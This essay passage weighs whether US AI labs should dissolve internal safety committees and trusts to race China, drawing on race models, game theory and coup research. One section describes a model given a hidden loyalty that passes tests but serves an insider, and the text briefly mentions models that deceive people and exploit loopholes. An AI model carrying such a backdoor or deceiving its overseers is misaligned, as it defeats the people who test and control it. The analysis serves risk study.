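Executives delay models too, so it matters who ordered a hold. Anthropic restricts access to Mythos, its model for organisations working on cybersecurity and biomedical research, and in November it delayed a training run by six weeks. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argues that progress in open-weight models has made the dispute about restricting Mythos irrelevant. If so, the restriction may have cost Anthropic sales for a benefit that did not last. But dissolving the trust would not have prevented the restriction unless the trust's directors had insisted on it.

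Outsiders would also need something to compare the holds with. If OpenAI usually takes six weeks to release a model after training it, and took nine weeks to release one that the committee held, the committee probably added about three weeks. The lab might have needed some of that time to fix a fault it would have had to fix anyway. Late chips and failed training runs also delay models, so a lab that wants to move faster would need to know whether its committee delays it more than these problems do.

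The outside evaluators who now have employee-like access at both labs are well placed to check such a record, and they could confirm the dates without revealing how a model works. Premise 3 would have the evidence it now lacks if they found that researchers had sat idle for weeks several times a year. But if the committee had mostly read test results while everyone else kept working, removing it would gain the labs almost no time against China.

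## What removing the checks would do to safety and to power at home

There is little evidence that internal checks have slowed American labs much. A supporter of the rivalry argument could still say that a small gain in speed is worth having if removing the checks does no harm, so premise 5 also depends on how much harm it would do. A lab without checks may take more risks with a dangerous model, and fewer people will control that model.

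### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, x, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is x − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

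Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with an e of 0 doesn't care who wins, and one with an e of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Someone who shares Leopold Aschenbrenner's fear of a permanent dictatorship would put e close to 1, while someone who thinks China mainly wants AI for its factories would choose a lower number.

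Suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. The leader is ahead by D and chooses safety level s. The rival can win only by choosing a level below s − D. If it goes just below that, its chance of success, and so the value of winning, is almost s − D. If it accepts defeat, the leader succeeds with probability s, which is worth s(1 − e) to the rival. The rival therefore accepts defeat as long as

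s − D ≤ s(1 − e), or s ≤ D/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as possible without losing, so it chooses a safety level of s = D/e, where D is its lead and e is the level of hostility, or 1 if D/e is more than 1. With D = 0.3 and e = 0.6, it chooses 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%. If hostility rises to e = 1 and the lead stays the same, it chooses 0.3, and the risk rises to 70%.

### Adding a safety committee

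Armstrong and colleagues did not consider internal checks, so the calculations that follow extend their model. Suppose the leader has a committee that keeps the leader's safety at 0.7 or above, and the rival has no such committee.

With D = 0.3 and e = 0.6, the rival can now win at any safety level below 0.4. Winning is worth almost 0.4 to it, while losing is worth 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, so it cuts its precautions and wins. The risk of disaster rises from 50% to slightly more than 60%. The rivalry argument is right in this case, because the committee has let a less careful developer win.

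With D = 0.5, the leader would choose a safety level of 0.83 even without a committee, so the minimum costs it nothing.

| Leader's advantage, D (with e = 0.6) | Risk without the committee | Winner with the committee | Risk with the committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 83% | Rival | 40% |
| 0.3 | 50% | Rival | 60% |
| 0.4 | 33% | Rival | 70% |
| 0.5 | 17% | Leader | 17% |

The committee does the most harm when the leader is almost far enough ahead to meet the minimum and still win. The leader can do both once D reaches 0.42, but at D = 0.4 the committee more than doubles the risk.

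When the race is close, with D below about 0.26, the committee reduces the risk of disaster, though the rival wins. At D = 0.1, a leader without a committee would cut its safety to 0.17 to stay in front. If the committee holds the leader at 0.7, the rival can win with a safety level of almost 0.6. The leader would even prefer this result. It values the rival's success at 0.4, so a 60% chance of that is worth 0.24, while its own victory at a safety level of 0.17 is worth only 0.17. When D is between about 0.26 and 0.42, the committee increases the risk.

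That reduction would not reassure someone who puts e at 1. They see a Chinese success as worth nothing, so they would prefer an American win with a 17% chance of avoiding disaster to a Chinese win with a 60% chance. Much of the disagreement about internal checks may be about whether a Chinese victory would be that bad.

The model also understates how useful the committee could be, because it assumes that the leader already chooses the safest level that still wins. Real executives can misjudge their lead. Suppose it is 0.5, but the chief executive thinks it is 0.3 and chooses a safety level of 0.5. A committee that insisted on a safety level of 0.7 would cut the risk from 50% to 30%, and the lab would still win. A chief executive who knew the real lead might also choose 0.5, to profit from a faster release.

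A minimum safety level that applied to both labs would work much better. With D = 0.3, a rival that had to stay at 0.7 or above could not overtake the leader, even if the leader raised its own safety almost to 1. This supports Dario Amodei's preference for rules that bind every lab and, eventually, China. Export controls help by increasing D. If they raised it from 0.3 to 0.42, the leader could satisfy its committee without losing.

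### What the model leaves out

In the model, a D of 0.3 means that the leader can give up 0.3 more safety than its rival before the two are level. Nobody knows how many months that represents, so estimates of the American lead in months do not show which row of the table describes the United States and China.

The teams in the paper's model are also labs, not countries, so the rival that overtakes a cautious American lab may be American too. Competition among American labs can itself be dangerous. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, every team knows every team's capability, and e is 1, the paper's formulas give an average risk of 67% with two teams and 83% with five.

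The risk also rises when teams know how capable their competitors are. If there are two teams and neither knows its own capability or the other's, the average risk is 50%, because neither can tell whether the other is close behind. Public tests that measure the American lead help people judge the rivalry argument, but in this model they could also make the labs less careful.

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a fuller model could include uncertain information, levels of enmity that vary between teams, and a race that unfolds over time. Their model also omits theft, copying, and safety work that makes an AI system more useful to customers. Such safety work might not slow a lab down.

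### Tests need someone who can stop

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that racing is a mistake even for a country that cares only about its own interests. They define racing as letting the goal of reaching AGI first drive nearly every decision about advanced AI. For much of the argument they accept their opponents' assumptions, including that AGI may arrive soon and give whoever controls it the power to dominate everyone else.

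One of their arguments, which applies directly to safety committees, borrows a simple picture from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. In it, a developer is safe as long as its models stay within the range of abilities it knows how to handle. Safety research extends that range, while ordinary research moves the models closer to its limit. Tests can warn a developer that its models are about to exceed the limit, but the warning is useless if nobody can stop development.

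Much safety research consists of such tests. If a lab cannot stop because a competitor is close behind, that research loses much of its value, even if the lab keeps funding it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a lab moving twice as fast has half as long to study each generation of models before the next.

Without a committee, a lab's chief executive can still stop a release, but is also the person under the most pressure to go ahead. A committee whose members don't run the business is more likely to act on an unwelcome test result, provided it learns about the result in time.

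Internal checks have not always protected safety work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that OpenAI disbanded its "Superalignment" team in 2024 and reportedly broke a promise to give the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured. The charity controlled OpenAI throughout. If the checks are that weak, removing them would harm safety less but also save the lab less time.

Supporters of speed reply that researchers need the most capable models in order to learn how to control them. Abiri answers that researchers already have full access to models that deceive people and exploit loopholes, and still struggle to fix them. He thinks they lack understanding more than access. He also points to the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists who had voluntarily paused some genetic experiments agreed on containment levels that let the research continue.

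Both sides are partly right about whether checks would limit safety researchers' access to models. A rule that stopped a lab from building its next model could deprive researchers of something they need to study, but a delay to its public release would not.

### Would China respond to restraint?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also use a payoff table from game theory to compare racing with holding back. Supporters of racing see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff when both countries race, because they think such a race is more dangerous than its supporters admit. They also lower the payoff for racing alone, because they think a country that does so is less likely to dominate the other than supporters assume.

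| What the United States does | Payoff if China holds back | Payoff if China races |
|---|---|---|
| Holds back | 3 | 0 |
| Races | 3, down from 4 | 1, down from 2 |

The paper concludes that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is true only of strict dominance, because racing now does as well as holding back if China holds back, and better if China races. On these payoffs, a country that could not influence its opponent would have no reason to hold back and some reason to race.

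The argument therefore depends on whether American restraint makes Chinese restraint more likely. Given the payoffs, restraint is the better choice only if it cuts the chance that China races by more than a third. For example, if China would race with 90% probability against a racing America, American restraint would have to bring that below 60%. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against relying on the exact numbers, and the required effect would be smaller if cooperation brought the further benefits they expect.

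Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum have grounds for thinking that China is open to influence. In 2025 they saw little government investment in the most advanced models, and researchers were still moving between countries. This evidence is weaker now that Chinese state companies have invested in DeepSeek and officials restrict some specialists' travel. They do not say what a country should do if its opponent will race whatever happens, which a supporter of the rivalry argument would say is the case that matters.

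Even if American restraint could influence Beijing, one lab's governance trust probably would not. Anthropic's independent directors give Chinese officials little reason to slow their own developers. Those officials might pay more attention if American labs publicly dissolved their oversight bodies to beat China, since that would support the view that the United States was racing.

### Dangerous abilities spread

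In his article, Abiri accepts that competition affects national security and asks whether giving up safeguards would make a country more secure. He considers the threats in the order he expects them: cyberattacks and mass-produced disinformation, then help with biological weapons, then AI that people cannot control. He argues in each case that a country that rushes a dangerous ability into use also makes it easier for its enemies to obtain.

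He grants that the bargain might be rational if a year of superiority brought decisive benefits, such as securing vital infrastructure or achieving a breakthrough in defence. But he expects competitors to catch up within months, because researchers change jobs, developers publish their methods and models leak. The weights of Meta's LLaMA model leaked in March 2023, and people soon built many other models from it.

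The rapid spread of AI also limits what an American committee can achieve. If a Chinese developer releases an equally capable open-weight model four months later, the committee has delayed the danger by four months at most, not prevented it. Society could still use that time to prepare. Software companies could repair the flaws that the model had found, and companies that sell synthetic DNA could screen orders better.

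Safety methods can spread in the same way. Abiri explains that some supporters of speed see this as a disadvantage, because a country that slows down to study safety bears the whole burden while its rivals use the results and keep racing. Rendall and colleagues see it as an advantage, since no country benefits when its rival loses control of a superintelligent system. They note that during the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. An American lab could likewise tell Chinese developers how to keep a model under control without giving them the model.

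### Winning a race that nobody controls

Rendall and colleagues describe three ways a race to superintelligence could go badly: the United States could lose it, the race could start a war, or people could lose control of the AI. Internal checks have little influence on the risk of war, because China might feel just as threatened by a superintelligent system whether or not the lab that built it has a trust.

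Loss of control is different, because a safety committee exists partly to prevent it. The winner of the race gains nothing if it cannot control what it has built. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials afraid of falling behind might "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control". The size of the risk is disputed. In a 2023 survey, 40% of AI researchers put the chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043 at 50% or more.

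The best reply is Aschenbrenner's argument that the United States could later give up part of its lead to improve safety. The race model partly supports him, because a leader that is further ahead (a larger D) can choose a higher level of safety (s).

Rendall and colleagues answer that he assumed the United States would want to use its lead this way, but that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligent AI would have the goals its makers intended. They also doubt that China would do nothing while the United States pulled ahead.

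Their first answer matters more for internal checks. A lead makes people safer only if someone later decides to use it for caution. By then the lab may be close to enormous profits, and its executives will have been telling everyone to hurry for years. A lab that abolished its committee to build up a lead would have removed the people most likely to insist on using that lead for caution.

### How AI could help a small group seize power

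Many supporters of the rivalry argument want the United States to win so that democracies will control the most powerful AI. But a democracy can lose control of AI to some of its own citizens. In 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought examined this danger in their paper "AI-Enabled Coups".

Someone who wants to overthrow a government normally needs many helpers. Soldiers have to follow orders, and officials have to keep the state running. Any of them can refuse or warn others. Aschenbrenner feared that obedient machines would let a foreign dictator do without such people, and the Forethought paper applies the same reasoning to democracies. It describes three ways in which AI could make a coup easier:

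- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only them.
- Someone inside a lab could give a model a secret loyalty, so that it behaved normally in tests but served that person when it mattered.
- A few people could have sole access to AI that was better than any human expert at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

The second and third ways could begin inside a lab, where an internal check might help. Independent directors could order a search for hidden loyalties, or ask why the chief executive was using a model that nobody else could see. They could also dismiss an executive who refused to answer. In a company where the chief executive controls the board, an employee who discovered such a plot would have to go to the government or the press.

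But a careful conspirator might hide a secret loyalty in a model from overseers who do not work in the lab every day. Technical audits and strict limits on who can alter a model would probably catch more. A lab can adopt both without a trust, but a trust or a charity can act on what the auditors find even when the chief executive objects.

A coup would also make it easier for AI to escape human control. Someone who used AI to replace disloyal soldiers would depend on it completely, and would have few people left to help if it stopped obeying.

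### Who would gain the power

If Anthropic dissolved its trust and let stockholders fill the trust's four seats, the co-founders could use their voting majority to choose all seven directors. Only four of the seven co-founders would have to agree.

At OpenAI, the charity's power to appoint directors would presumably pass to the stockholders. No founder holds a majority of the stock, so investors might gain more power than Sam Altman would. But investors pressed for his return when the charity's board dismissed him in 2023, and they could again be reluctant to challenge a successful chief executive.

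The public would not gain a vote in either case. Government control would reduce the danger from executives, but a president or defence secretary could also misuse AI that obeyed every order. Davidson acknowledged in episode 46 of AXRP (2025), a podcast on AI safety, that heads of state in democracies start out heavily constrained by checks and balances. A private lab that prohibits mass surveillance in its contracts, as Anthropic did, may add another constraint. A future chief executive might be more willing to cooperate with the government, and independent directors could then object.

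### Would rule by a foreign autocracy be worse?

A supporter of the rivalry argument can accept all of this and still consider Chinese domination the greater danger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the fear that an authoritarian state whose AI gave it a decisive advantage might abolish free elections and impose totalitarian control far beyond its borders. An American executive with too much power would at least begin in a country with independent courts, a free press and a tradition of changing its leaders. Americans might therefore recover from a period of corporate dominance, whereas defeat by a foreign dictatorship could be permanent.

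This is a reasonable judgement about the danger from a company that becomes too powerful, but it is less convincing about a successful coup. Someone who used AI to overthrow the American government would have defeated the courts and ended free elections. They would have little reason to respect the country's values, and their rule could last as long as a foreign dictator's.

The comparison also depends on how much the checks affect each danger. Suppose foreign domination would be three times as bad as a takeover at home. If removing the checks raised the chance of a domestic takeover by 0.3 percentage points, it would have to lower the chance of foreign domination by more than 0.1 points to be worthwhile on these grounds. Nobody has measured either effect. But a committee that delays a release for two weeks while research continues barely changes China's chance of winning, so abolishing the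 committee could do more harm than good even if it increased the domestic danger only slightly.

### Courts, voters and rival companies

Another reply is that a lab that dissolved its trust would still face the many outside restraints that apply to other American companies. Prosecutors can charge executives who break the law, Congress can regulate their companies, and customers can switch to a competitor. Zuckerberg has controlled Meta under these restraints for many years without threatening to overthrow the government.

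These restraints have had effects, including when state attorneys general helped persuade OpenAI to keep its charity in control in 2025. But Stanford HAI, Stanford University's AI research institute, published a less reassuring interview about *The Tech Coup*, a book by the former European legislator Marietje Schaake. The interview describes powers that once belonged only to states "seeping into the hands of private companies" without the checks and balances that the rule of law requires.

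Competition among American labs is probably the strongest outside restraint on them at present. Several have models of similar ability, so a chief executive who misused one would face opponents with tools almost as good. That protection would disappear if AI began to improve itself quickly and one lab pulled far ahead of the others.

Courts and elections would also struggle to keep up with such a lab. The government's case to break up Meta took almost five years, and Americans elect a president every four years. If a few months could decide the contest with China, a few months could also put a lab beyond the reach of American courts and voters. An internal check can act faster, because directors can meet the same day and dismiss a chief executive without a trial. If AI develops slowly enough for courts and voters to restrain the labs, a safety committee's delay of a few weeks is unlikely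 to decide the contest with China.
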